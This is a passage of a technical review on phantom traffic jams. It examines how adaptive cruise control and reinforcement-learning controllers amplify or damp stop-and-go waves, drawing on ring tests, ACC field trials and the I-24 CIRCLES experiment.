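The site is less suited to showing how waves begin. It has three interchanges in 6.75 km, so no part of it is far from a ramp. Waves that formed further downstream can also reach it, since some travel as far as 50 km, according to *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025). The outer lane had more waves than the inner one on all six mornings, but they travelled less far. Ji and colleagues think the ramps may explain this. *Open-Source METANET Calibration for Reproducible Freeway Traffic Macroscopic Simulation* (2026) attributes the westbound waves to the layout of the road, but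 does not test that against other causes. Ji and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers still lacked enough data to explain statistically how waves start.

### How large are everyday perturbations?

In the simulations described earlier, a single driver had to slow by 20 to 35 km/h to start a jam. The nearest motorway measurements are these:

| Disturbance | Measured speeds | What the figure describes |
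|---|---|---|
| Lorry clusters in free flow, A5 | Dips of up to 15 km/h and more | One-minute average over three lanes |
| Object dropped from a pickup truck, I-24 | 14 to 68 km/h | Waves upstream of the blocked lane |
| Sideswipe crash, I-24 | 14 to 31 km/h | Waves upstream of two blocked lanes |
| Severe rear-end crash, I-24 | 0 to 24 km/h | Waves upstream of two blocked lanes |

The I-24 figures, from Gloudemans and colleagues, describe developed waves behind incidents, so they measure the resulting waves rather than the size of an everyday trigger. Of the three incidents, the dropped object produced the widest swing in speed, even though someone cleared it after about two and a half minutes. Traffic behind the crashes was already so slow that its speed had less room to vary.

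The lorry clusters are everyday perturbations, but their dips are not directly comparable with the simulated threshold, because the dips are in one-minute average speeds and the threshold is for one car. At 6,800 vehicles per hour, each average covers about 113 vehicles. One car that slows by 30 km/h lowers it by less than 0.3 km/h, so the detectors would miss the kind of braking that started jams in the simulations. A dip of 15 km/h in the average means many drivers slowed down together, which may be enough to start a jam even though 15 km/h is below the threshold for one car.

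For a fair comparison, researchers would have to count how often single cars in free flow slow by 10, 20 or 30 km/h, and record what happens behind them. They can't get this from the I-24 wave counts, because Ji and colleagues averaged speeds over short stretches of road and then built artificial trajectories without lane changes. They could get it from the original recordings, which give each vehicle's position 25 times a second, with an average error of about half a metre along the road. Following the disturbance from car to car would be harder, because the system often loses a vehicle under a bridge and records it as a new one on the other side.

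## Do automated vehicles already on the road amplify braking?

The most common automated cars on motorways are ordinary cars using adaptive cruise control. In road and track tests, most of these systems amplified slowdowns, especially when set to a short following gap. Researchers know less about how the response changes with the depth of a slowdown, which is what matters in metastable traffic.

Manufacturers protect their ACC software as intellectual property, according to *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021), so an outsider usually can't tell whether a hand-written formula or a trained network chooses the acceleration. Researchers instead record how a car responds and fit a formula to the recording. A good fit describes the car's behaviour but doesn't show how its makers designed the software.

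### Seven models behind a lead car

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers they do not name. Each car followed a lead car with its ACC on, while the lead car drove four speed profiles:

- slow oscillations between 89 and 79 km/h, then between 89 and 72 km/h, with each speed held for at least 30 seconds
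- steps from 56 up to 89 km/h and back
- steps from 105 up to 121 km/h and back
- sudden dips of 10, 16, 24 and 32 km/h from 89 km/h, each held for five seconds

The researchers fitted each car's recordings with a model much like the driver model in the second section, except that the desired speed rises linearly with headway. Under the fitted models, all seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

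None of the cars came close to passing the simple linear test, α + 2β ≥ 2V′. Using the fitted constants, α + 2β was 0.48 for the best car, a compact SUV at its longest setting, which needed at least 1.08. For the worst, a full-size SUV at its shortest setting, it was 0.54, and the car needed at least 3.64. The cars responded weakly to speed differences, with β between 0.12 and 0.34 per second, compared with 0.5 for the simulated driver B. They responded even more weakly to headway. A car that brakes gently at first has to brake harder later. In *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) attribute this weak response to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride.

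The finding that these cars are unstable is more certain than the fitted constants. The project poster *Phantom Traffic Jams from Adaptive Cruise Controlled Vehicles*, by Gunter, Jansen and colleagues, reports an early fit with quite different constants, but every car is unstable with those too.

To check the result without a fitted formula, the team put seven identical cars in a line behind a lead car, all at the shortest setting. The lead car slowed from 80 to 71 km/h. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 40 km/h, when its ACC switched off and the driver took over. The drop in speed had grown from 10 to 40 km/h, by an average factor of 1.23 per car. The fitted formula had predicted growth to only 34 km/h.

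At a gain of 1.23 per car, a 10 km/h dip in speed grows to within the jam-starting range of the earlier simulations, 20 to 35 km/h, at the fourth follower and exceeds it at the seventh. Lines of consecutive ACC cars this long are rare in ordinary traffic. If one car in five uses ACC and they are randomly mixed, the chance that a given car and the three behind it all use ACC is 1 in 625. For seven cars in a row, it is about 1 in 78,000. Whether a dip grows this much therefore depends heavily on the drivers between the ACC cars.

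### Why a longer gap helps less with slow waves

An earlier field study of a single 2015 luxury electric car gives the gain at each frequency. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, state it in decibels, where

gain = 10^(dB/20)

Gains in decibels add from car to car, so ten identical cars, each with a peak gain of 1.25 dB, have a combined peak gain of 12.5 dB, or a factor of 4.2.

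| | Shortest gap setting | Longest gap setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted time gap | 0.52 s | 1.69 s |
| Oscillations that grow | Longer than about 18 s per cycle | Longer than about 53 s per cycle |
| Oscillation that grows most | 31 s per cycle | 101 s per cycle |
| Peak gain | 1.25 dB, or 1.15 | 0.386 dB, or 1.05 |
| Growth over ten cars at the peak | 4.2 times | 1.6 times |

A speed oscillation of 5 km/h would therefore grow to 21 km/h at the shortest setting and 8 km/h at the longest. The 21 km/h figure may be somewhat high, because the constants printed in the study give a peak gain of 1.11 dB per car, or 3.6 times over ten cars.

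The longer gap looks much safer mainly because it damps the faster oscillations. In the previous section's I-24 example, a car went through a stop-and-go cycle about every minute and a half. For an oscillation that slow, the printed constants give a gain of about 1.04 at either setting. The formula can't predict what happens in a full stop-and-go wave, but it suggests that choosing the longest gap would do little to stop slow waves from growing.

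The same difference between fast and slow oscillations makes tests with only a few cars misleading. The researchers simulated a line of these cars behind a lead car that braked suddenly. At the longest setting, the dip in speed shrank over the first 15 cars but began to grow again in lines of more than about 30. A sudden dip contains both fast and slow oscillations, and the slow ones are left to grow after the fast ones die out.

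### Ten cars on a flat circle and a hilly course

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested lines of cars of different makes. On the AstaZero track in Sweden, five cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond and amplified speed changes, according to the review by Korbmacher and colleagues. *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) reports that the cars' steady speeds ranged from about 13 to 27 m/s (47 to 97 km/h).

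For the larger test, in October 2019, Ciuffo and colleagues took ten cars, including three Teslas, two Audis and a Toyota RAV4, to the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary. A robotised Smart led them around a nearly flat circle 300 metres across at 30 or 40 km/h. It braked at 3 m/s² to a set lower speed, then accelerated at 1 m/s² back to its original speed.

At the shortest gap setting, the dip more than doubled between the first follower and the last. At the medium setting it stayed about the same size, and at the longest it shrank by almost half. The order of the cars made little difference. Long gaps did better here than in the American tests, perhaps because these dips were short and the line had only ten cars, which would have made slow growth hard to see.

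The hilly course removed most of that advantage. The leader only held a steady speed there, but the cars slowed slightly where a descent turned into a climb. In one run at the shortest setting, the first car slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. Perturbations also grew at the longest setting, though only among the first few cars. Some of this growth came from the hill, which slowed every car directly. The RAV4 seemed to damp speed changes on both courses, at every setting. Ciuffo and colleagues want more tests before they call it string stable, since its place in the line may have helped.

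Long gaps also reduce flow. The long-gap lines consistently carried the fewest vehicles, and only the short-gap lines matched human drivers at about 2,000 vehicles per hour. After a dip of 20 km/h, however, the flow of a short-gap line fell by 407 vehicles per hour as the cars sped up again, to about the level of the medium-gap line. The medium-gap line lost 106 vehicles per hour and the long-gap line lost 4. Much like metastable free flow, a short-gap line therefore has high capacity only until someone brakes.

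### Does the depth of the dip matter?

Gunter and colleagues judged every car by a linear formula, which gives the same gain for a speed dip of 1 km/h as for one of 30 km/h. If real cars behaved that way, ACC could amplify a perturbation but could not have a threshold of its own. Three results suggest that the gain in real cars depends on the size of the dip.

At ZalaZONE, three short-gap runs at 40 km/h differed only in how far the leader slowed:

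| Leader's dip | Loss of flow while speeding up again |
|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 78 vehicles per hour |
| 15 km/h | 171 vehicles per hour |
| 20 km/h | 349 vehicles per hour |

Doubling the dip more than quadrupled the loss of flow. These are single runs, and another 20 km/h dip reduced flow by 407 vehicles per hour, so the figures are imprecise. Flow is also the product of speed and density, so the loss could grow more than proportionally with the dip even if the line's gain were constant. The pattern reversed at the longest setting, where the lines damped deep dips more strongly than shallow ones and lost less flow. Whether a deeper dip does more harm may therefore depend on the setting the driver chooses.

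The American data contain a similar hint. The researchers fitted each formula to gentle 10 km/h oscillations, then used it to predict the other tests. In 13 of the 14 combinations of car and gap setting, its speed error was largest for the sudden dips, so a formula fitted to a gentle test does not reliably predict a harder one. The dips were briefer as well as deeper, so depth alone may not explain the errors.

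Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control*, offer one explanation for why ACC can amplify braking. They studied Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose ACC was hand-designed at the time. A planner set a target speed, and a lower-level controller followed it within fixed limits on acceleration and braking. They show that a string-stable version of the planner would damp speed changes of any size without these limits, but can amplify large ones with them.

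A rough calculation shows how the limit creates a threshold. Their formula for the acceleration limit gives about 0.67 m/s² at 80 km/h. Suppose the leader speeds up at 2 m/s² and the follower is set to keep a time gap of 1.5 seconds. If the follower accelerates at its limit until it matches the leader's new speed, a speed change of Δv adds about Δv²/2 metres to the gap, while the target gap grows by 1.5 Δv. These increases are equal when Δv is 3 m/s (11 km/h). The follower can settle without going faster than the leader after a change of 2 m/s, but after a change of 5 m/s it is about 5 metres too far behind and has to exceed the leader's speed to catch up. The next car then faces a larger speed change than the leader made.

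The braking limit instead leaves the gap too short, so the follower has to slow below the leader's speed. Zhou and colleagues found the first kind of overshoot in recordings of a Honda Civic, a Tesla Model X and a Toyota Prius, whose ACC software is not public. In their simulations, the effect was weaker when the leader soon returned to its old speed, because the leader then closed part of the gap itself.

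In a very deep slowdown, the ACC may not determine the outcome. In one incident the team recorded, motorway traffic stopped from about 90 km/h in ten seconds, and the human driver, not the ACC, did the braking. It reached around 5 m/s², almost twice the limit the team had seen in ACC cars. When they gave a real car running Openpilot a strict braking limit, its driver had to take over at 10 m/s while approaching a stopped car. A controller's gain for light braking therefore reveals little about such events, because the driver's reaction or an emergency braking system determines the slowdown that the next car must respond to.

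### Human drivers as the benchmark

ACC that amplifies braking could still be an improvement if human drivers amplify it more. Motoring Research's *Adaptive cruise control could kill the phantom traffic jam* reports that Ford and Vanderbilt University compared drivers with and without ACC on a closed course and concluded that ACC could reduce phantom jams. The road test in Vanderbilt University's *Road test proves adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem* (2019) does not contradict this, because it measured whether a perturbation shrinks from car to car. Gunter and colleagues left the comparison with human drivers for later work.

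Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, argue that human drivers keep traffic smoother than ACC does. They compared 25 human drivers in Hefei with a simulated line of ACC cars. The human line stayed smooth behind a leader averaging 39 km/h, while six stop-and-go waves formed in the simulated one. They attribute the difference to the gaps people leave. Above a certain speed, the longest of these gaps grow faster than in proportion to speed, which gives drivers room to absorb a small slowdown. In recordings of 22 production ACC systems, gaps grew nearly linearly with speed.

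The comparison is weaker than it looks because the ACC cars were only simulated, with constants from the older American tests, and the human result comes from one selected run. Jiang, who co-wrote this paper, had also reported in 2014 that speed variations in a line of 25 drivers in Hefei grew towards the back. Even if people vary their gaps usefully, a line of human drivers may not reliably damp braking.

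### Do newer cars do better?

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from new analysis of old recordings. Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that commercial ACC is not string stable, but the production-car tests they reviewed were published in 2021 or earlier. In *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026), Geffen, Shang and colleagues used the Joint Research Centre's public database, which *openACC* introduced in 2020.

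They found that electric cars under ACC held their speed more evenly than petrol and diesel cars. Among ten followers of each kind, the median speed variation was 0.39 m/s for electric cars and 0.66 m/s for the others. The result is plausible because electric motors respond faster and can brake smoothly by recovering energy, and it could mean that traffic will improve as electric cars replace older ones. But holding a steadier speed doesn't establish that a car has a gain below 1. Ciuffo and colleagues found no difference in string stability between electric and other cars at ZalaZONE, and the 2015 car with the 1.25 dB peak was electric.

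Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* that an ACC could be string stable without radio links if it responded to more than one car ahead. Responding to more than one car ahead also stopped the oscillations in the three-car test on a virtual ring, although there the information came by radio.

### Self-driving fleets and the drivers around them

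Self-driving cars, which need no supervising driver, have only recently joined fast traffic in numbers. The robotaxi company Waymo began offering the public motorway trips in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Its cars may follow others differently on motorways than on city streets, because speeds are higher and lines of cars are longer. A recording of a car's path also doesn't show whether a formula or a neural network chose the acceleration.

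Highly automated cars tend to leave longer time gaps than human drivers, both when moving and when stopped, according to earlier work cited by Geffen and colleagues. Longer gaps should help absorb braking, but Lyu and colleagues found that automated followers were more likely than human ones to amplify slow speed changes in most conditions. The two findings are compatible, since the 2015 electric car at its longest gap setting also damped fast oscillations and amplified slow ones.

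Long gaps also leave less room for other drivers. The simulated B drivers from the second section have an average headway of 44.4 metres. If one in ten were replaced by an automated car that keeps a time gap one second longer, and the density stayed the same, the remaining drivers' headway would shrink to about 42 metres, the edge of the range in which they amplify even small perturbations. The automated cars would then have to damp perturbations more strongly just to keep the traffic as stable as it was.

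Human drivers may also fill those gaps. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a test in which a Dutch-led team drove seven cars with ACC and lane-centring for almost 500 km on public roads, and other drivers kept cutting in. Each cut-in forces the car behind to open a new gap, usually by braking. Cut-ins also break up the line of automated cars, which may help, because the team found that more than three or four of these cars in a row became too unstable.

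Whether a slowdown grows or shrinks after the automated car depends on the driver behind it. The two human drivers on the virtual ring probably damped the slowdown that the automated car had amplified, but they were taking part in an experiment. A commuter who is tired or following closely may slow down more than the automated car did.

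## How well do learned controllers smooth stop-and-go waves?

In simulation, learned controllers can damp stop-and-go waves even when they drive only one car in 25. There is much less evidence from real roads, and it comes mainly from one five-day motorway test in which the cars ran several kinds of controller. Almost all the studies use traffic in which waves form anyway, so they measure how well a controller shrinks a wave but don't show whether it would raise or lower the critical amplitude of metastable traffic.

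### One controlled car on a ring

The first car to smooth traffic around a whole ring of human drivers had a hand-designed controller. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2018) describes the experiment, in which 21 or 22 cars circled a 260-metre track. The experimenters told the drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that only the controlled car would smooth the traffic. A wave formed in every run, after 55 to 161 seconds.

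The controller, called FollowerStopper, holds a set speed and slows down only when the gap ahead becomes short. It starts to slow at a gap of 6 metres if both cars are at the same speed, and at 15 metres if it is closing in at 3 m/s. When the set speed matches the average speed of the traffic, a gap opens as the car ahead speeds away and closes as that car reaches the wave. The controlled car rarely has to brake, so the drivers behind it don't have to either.

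With a set speed of 7.5 m/s, the standard deviation of speed fell from 3.31 to 0.64 m/s, fuel use fell by 43 per cent and flow rose by 14 per cent. These figures compare the first period with a wave to the best period under control. When the researchers raised the set speed to 8 m/s, slightly faster than the traffic was moving, a wave reappeared. A trained human driver who held a set speed in the same way halved the speed variation. Another controller, which used its own average speed over the past 38 seconds as its target, reduced the variation by 55 per cent but slightly reduced flow.

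After the researchers switched FollowerStopper off, the wave returned before the run ended 104 seconds later. This suggests that the traffic was linearly unstable, because metastable traffic would have stayed smooth without a large enough disturbance. But the standard deviation of speed was still 1.14 m/s in the last period under control, so such a disturbance may already have been present.

### How a network learns to smooth traffic

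FollowerStopper's designers wrote its rules by hand. A Berkeley team in the same consortium instead used deep reinforcement learning, according to Caltrans (2021), California's transport department. At each step of a simulation, a neural network receives an observation, a short list of numbers such as the car's speed, the gap and the speed of the car ahead. It returns an action, usually an acceleration. The simulator then moves all the cars and calculates a reward, the score for that step. After many runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by a higher total reward become more likely. Most of the studies below use proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that keeps each adjustment small.

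Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* that a network rewarded only for its own car's speed learns to tailgate unless its designers limit the speeds it can output.

Flow, a software platform introduced in 2017, connects such algorithms to the traffic simulator SUMO. The 22-car ring became a standard benchmark for it. Poudel, Li and Heaslip (2023), in *EnduRL*, ran several controllers on this ring, each in a single car:

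| Controller | Time to smooth the traffic | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| None (simulated humans only) | Never | 3.58 m/s |
| Flow-type network that sees only the car ahead | 74 s | 5.25 m/s |
| FollowerStopper | 108 s | 5.20 m/s |
| Controller that follows its own average speed | 119 s | 5.33 m/s |

All three controllers smoothed the traffic and reached nearly the same speed, though the network did so soonest. A single-lane ring with 21 identical human drivers is an easy test.

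It is also a test in unstable traffic. The simulated humans follow the intelligent driver model. With 5-metre cars and the constants that Poudel and colleagues list, they would travel at about 5.3 m/s in steady flow. At that speed, b² − c² is 0.40, but stability requires at least 0.54 under the linear test from the second section, so even a tiny perturbation grows into a wave.

Researchers often deliberately choose constants that make simulated traffic unstable. In *Integrated Framework of Vehicle Dynamics, Instabilities, Energy Models, and Sparse Flow Smoothing*, Lee, Gunter and colleagues (2021) note that SUMO does not directly produce stop-and-go waves. They chose constants for the intelligent driver model that make traffic unstable near the critical density, so that small perturbations grow into waves within 10 to 30 seconds, and added random noise to the accelerations to start the waves.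 This guarantees that a controller has waves to smooth. But Treiber and colleagues obtained metastable traffic from the same model with slightly different constants, so researchers could test controllers there too.

### Training on recorded motorway drives

Lichtlé and colleagues trained the I-24 network from the first section with one automated car between a leader, which replays four recorded drives with waves, and 24 simulated humans. They left out free-flowing drives, which would have given the network nothing to smooth. At each step, the reward is

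reward = −0.06 E − 0.02 a² − 0.6 G − 0.005 h/v

Here E is the average fuel consumption rate of the 25 cars, a is the automated car's acceleration, and h/v is its time gap. G is 1 if the gap is outside the allowed range and 0 otherwise. The last term applies only at gaps above 10 metres and speeds above 1 m/s.

The penalty grows with the square of the acceleration, so gentle braking is penalised less than hard braking for the same loss of speed. Losing 3 m/s in a single one-second step adds a penalty of 0.18, while losing it evenly over three steps adds 0.06 in total. Long gaps are penalised lightly, with four extra seconds of time gap adding 0.02 per step, as much as an acceleration of 1 m/s². The network can therefore score well by leaving a long gap and using it to absorb the leader's braking. A hand-written rule makes the car close up once the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds, whichever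 is longer.

The 50-second training runs limit what the network can learn about the traffic behind it. If every driver reacts about 1.5 seconds after the one ahead, a slowdown takes 36 seconds to reach the last of the 24 human drivers, so only the automated car's actions in the first 14 seconds can affect that driver's fuel use within the run. If a slowdown grows behind those 24 cars, the score doesn't change, even though the 2015 electric car in the previous section amplified some slowdowns by an amount that was noticeable only in lines of more than 30 cars.

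The network also uses traffic data from the company INRIX, which give average speeds for stretches of about half a mile (0.8 km) with a three-minute delay. By the time the data arrive, a wave moving upstream at 16 km/h has travelled about one stretch. The network does not depend heavily on these data. On the test drive with the most waves, it improved fuel economy by 20.0 per cent with them and 16.9 per cent without.

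For the tests, Lichtlé and colleagues simulated 200 cars behind six drives that they had not used in training. The table gives the increase in miles per gallon for all the cars together, compared with human drivers alone:

| Test drive | 4% automated | 4%, with lane changes | 10% automated | 10%, with lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (free flow) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 10.9% | 12.6% |
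| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| 6 (most waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |

The fuel savings are slightly smaller than these percentages, because 15.4 per cent more miles per gallon means 13.3 per cent less fuel per mile. On the fifth drive, lane changes halved the benefit at 4 per cent automation. Drivers who cut in take up the gap that the automated car needs to absorb braking. They also fill road space that would otherwise be empty, and flow was highest when lane changes were possible. On the sixth drive, with 4 per cent automation and lane changes, flow fell by 5 per cent.

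The savings would also be smaller if the simulated humans drove more steadily. Below 18 m/s they are linearly unstable, and in the simulation without automated cars they created waves that were not in the leader's drive. Above 18 m/s, the same drivers are linearly stable, so their traffic could be metastable there. Testing this would require runs in which the leader drives steadily at high speed and then brakes once, a little harder each time. The recorded drives mix slowdowns of many sizes, so they can't show how large a slowdown must be to cause a jam instead of dying out.

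### A hundred cars on I-24

The CIRCLES consortium, a group of American universities working with carmakers and the Tennessee Department of Transportation, tested its controllers in real traffic from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that more than 150 trained drivers drove the cars along two fixed routes past the I-24 cameras. INFORMS (2023), the operations research society, adds that the 100 cars drove during the morning commute and that their control algorithms overrode the normal cruise control.

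The researchers expected to control only 1 to 3 per cent of the traffic, or about one car for every 30 to 100 human drivers (*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*). That is below the 4 per cent in the simulations of Lichtlé and colleagues, and the lower share could let disturbances grow much larger. If each human driver had a gain of only 1.03, a disturbance would grow by a factor of 2.4 over 30 drivers and 19 over 100. An automated car might therefore smooth the traffic just behind it but still leave most drivers in waves.

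The test also mixed learned and hand-designed controllers, so an average over the whole fleet would not isolate the effect of the learned ones. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers and their smoothing effect. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* covers a single car with a hand-designed controller. It uses the camera recordings to calculate how much speeds varied along the paths of individual cars, and concludes that this one car dissipated a stop-and-go wave.

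The only available figure for energy savings is second-hand. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (brainai-pro, 2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley team, reports that the field test suggests savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars. This estimate does not cover all traffic on the road.

An effect of that size is hard to detect by comparing test days with ordinary days. Ji and colleagues counted between 36 and 166 waves per lane on six weekday mornings on this road in late 2022. If the standard deviation of the daily count is half its average, the difference between five test mornings and five ordinary ones would have a standard error of 32 per cent of the average, so researchers could easily miss a true reduction of 15 per cent. They would need about 90 mornings of each kind for that reduction to be twice the standard error. Fuel use probably varies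 less from day to day, so fewer mornings might be enough to detect a change in it.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing cars close behind a controlled car with others on the same morning. But the two groups may differ in other ways, such as lane, distance from a ramp or time of arrival. A wave can also fade by chance after passing a controlled car. Switching the controllers on and off at random times, without telling the drivers, would make it easier to separate the controllers' effect from these differences.

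Caltrans (2024) reports that initial tests showed fewer phantom jams, but that researchers were still reviewing the data and revising the algorithm. The team also ran smaller tests in California in late 2023.

I-24 has stop-and-go traffic every day at rush hour, so the cars joined traffic that was already breaking down or was about to. The test can show that controllers damp existing waves. To learn whether they prevent a breakdown, researchers would have to look at the minutes before the first wave of the morning, when traffic may still be metastable.

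### Human drivers who brake harder

The simulated humans in most training runs accelerate and brake too gently. Poudel and colleagues compared accelerations from the intelligent driver model, with some added randomness, with 172,000 from the I-24 camera recordings. In the model, 92 per cent of accelerations were between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s². On the motorway, only 68 per cent were, and some reached 3 m/s² in either direction.

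Poudel and colleagues therefore made each simulated human brake or accelerate abruptly 10 to 30 times in six minutes, by up to 3 m/s². They spread the strengths evenly up to that limit, so only one perturbation in six was milder than 0.5 m/s². They drew the durations from the range in the recordings. Such a harsh test is useful for finding weaknesses but may exaggerate how often they would matter on the road.

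The Flow-type network that had smoothed traffic on the ring in 74 seconds did badly under these conditions. The table shows the flow on the ring, in vehicles per hour, at a density of 85 cars per kilometre. With only human drivers, the flow was 986.

| Controller | 5% automated | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-type network | 1,060 | 654 | 338 | 280 |
| FollowerStopper | 1,214 | 1,318 | 1,346 | 1,128 |
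| Efficiency version of the EnduRL network | 1,272 | 1,378 | 1,448 | 1,524 |

The older network still improved on human drivers when it controlled one car, but when it controlled 13, traffic flow was less than a third of the flow with human drivers. The automated cars' accelerations varied less than those of human drivers, so they were not driving erratically. A network trained as the only automated car on the ring may leave too much room when it follows copies of itself, and the extra room would add up along the line of cars.

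The EnduRL controller adds a second network that uses the positions and speeds of cars up to 50 metres ahead to predict whether congestion is forming or clearing. Poudel and colleagues trained one version for safety and stability and another for efficiency. When the car ahead slowed abruptly to 3 m/s for two seconds, the drop in speed behind the stability version was 9 per cent as large as that car's, compared with 53 per cent behind the Flow-type network.

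The best damping and the best flow therefore came from different controllers. Performance also declined in simulations of a road that narrows from eight lanes to two. The shortest time to collision was 4.7 seconds with 5 per cent of cars automated, above the study's critical threshold of 4 seconds, but only 1.55 seconds with 60 per cent automated. The prediction network was trained without other automated cars and became less accurate as their number grew.

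The abrupt braking makes EnduRL a better test of robustness than a ring with small random noise. But the human traffic was still linearly unstable, and Poudel and colleagues measured damping only for a slowdown to 3 m/s, so their results don't show how the same network would respond to a shallower or deeper one.

### Other ways to make training more realistic

In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021) trained a network on an unlimited supply of randomly generated leaders, rather than selected recorded drives. The leaders' speed changes resembled those of real drivers. The network could brake at up to 9 m/s², because earlier learned controllers could not make an emergency stop. Speed changes shrank along a line of five followers, behind both artificial and recorded leaders, and no car crashed. All five followers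 used the network, so the test does not cover human car-following. Five followers may also be too few to reveal speed changes that grow slowly along the line.

The car itself may differ from its simulated version. A controller that works well in a light car on a dry road may respond too late in a heavy one on a wet road. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) varies the automated car's weight, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip. The car drives third in a line whose leader follows an official American test cycle.

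In *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, Shen, Dai and colleagues warn that learned controllers often fit their training scenarios too closely and then do worse in real traffic. Their own system uses no neural network and adjusts only one parameter, the automated car's preferred speed, to the density of traffic. Their model of human driving has metastable ranges, so this is one of the few smoothing studies that could have measured a change in the critical amplitude. However, they optimised the system for high flow and small oscillations, and did not test it with progressively harder braking.

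Other researchers use real people instead of simulated drivers. Hasan and colleagues trained a network to advise a human driver what speed to hold, and tested it with 16 people in a driving simulator. It improved a combined measure of speed and smoothness by up to 40 per cent over the other advice systems they tried. idw's *Forschen gegen den Phantomstau* (September 2026) reported that Benjamin Seibold, who worked on the 2018 ring test, was running simulator studies at the Fraunhofer ITWM research institute in Germany on how human driving and automation together affect traffic flow. Seibold attributes phantom jams to unstable traffic, but a driving simulator could also test the metastable case, because researchers can repeat the same braking exactly and make it slightly harder each time.

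### One car as a buffer

In most of these studies, designers decide in advance which car will smooth the traffic. In *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation*, Korbmacher, Straub and colleagues (2025) instead trained all 15 to 25 cars on a 220-metre ring, each with its own network. Every network had the same reward, which favoured a speed of 10 m/s and a time gap of about one second and penalised near-collisions. During training, randomly chosen cars braked at 4 m/s² for up to three seconds, and the distance readings contained errors.

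In the fastest arrangement that still withstood disturbances, one car kept a very long gap, though nobody had assigned it that role, and the others followed closely behind one another. The long gap absorbed disturbances much as the gap in front of a car running FollowerStopper does.

A calculation shows why unequal gaps can help. In the simplest case, where drivers respond to headway and their own speed but not to the speed of the car ahead, slow oscillations on the ring don't grow if

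T₁² + T₂² + … + T_N² ≥ S

Here T₁ to T_N are the time gaps of the N cars, and S depends on how strongly the cars respond to headway. Traffic speed is the total free road divided by the sum of the time gaps, so traffic is fastest when that sum is as small as possible while the sum of the squared gaps is still large enough. One long gap adds more to the sum of squares than several medium ones with the same total.

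For example, suppose 20 cars share 120 metres of free road and S is 28.8. With equal time gaps, each car needs 1.2 seconds to satisfy the condition, and traffic moves at 5 m/s. If 19 cars keep 0.8 seconds, the last one needs 4.1 seconds. The total time gap falls from 24 to 19.3 seconds, and the speed rises to 6.2 m/s. Korbmacher and colleagues prove that one long gap with all others at the minimum gives the highest flow their stability condition allows.

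The condition applies only to small, slow oscillations, so it does not give a critical amplitude. It also adds up the effects of all the cars, so a slowdown can still grow along the 19 close followers before it reaches the buffer car. Korbmacher and colleagues found that sharing the buffer role among several cars reduces this problem in longer lines. On a motorway with several lanes, other drivers would also tend to move into the long gap.

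In a harder simulated test, they started 20 cars in a full traffic jam and ran the intelligent driver model twice with the same constants. With equal time gaps, the stop-and-go wave continued. With a buffer car, the jam dissolved and traffic became smooth. The strategy can therefore remove a large disturbance in at least this case, which a linear calculation could not establish. But the equal-gap run is not enough to determine whether that traffic was unstable or metastable, because a jam persists in both. Telling them apart would require starting the same 20 cars in smooth flow and adding a small disturbance.

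## Can a learned controller set off a jam?

In simulation it can. On real motorways, nobody appears to have traced a stop-and-go wave to a learned controller. An automated car could start a jam by braking for no reason, by amplifying a slowdown that reaches it, or by lowering the critical amplitude of the traffic around it. The evidence varies in strength:

| Route | Recorded on roads | Simulated | Only inferred |
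|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a perturbation | Sudden braking with nothing in the way, mostly from drivers' complaints | A jam after one slowdown of similar size | A jam on a real road after such braking |
| Amplifying one | Production ACC that amplifies slowdowns, with software of unknown design | Neural networks that amplify slowdowns | A real jam behind a run of cars with learned controllers |
| Lowering the critical amplitude | One hand-designed controller, in a test with three cars | Denser traffic that jams after milder braking | The effect of a large fleet with one learned controller |

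### Braking with nothing in the way

When an automated system suddenly slows a car for no visible reason, drivers call it phantom braking. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated the problem in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from February 2022 to June 2026. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,900 unique reports from all sources.

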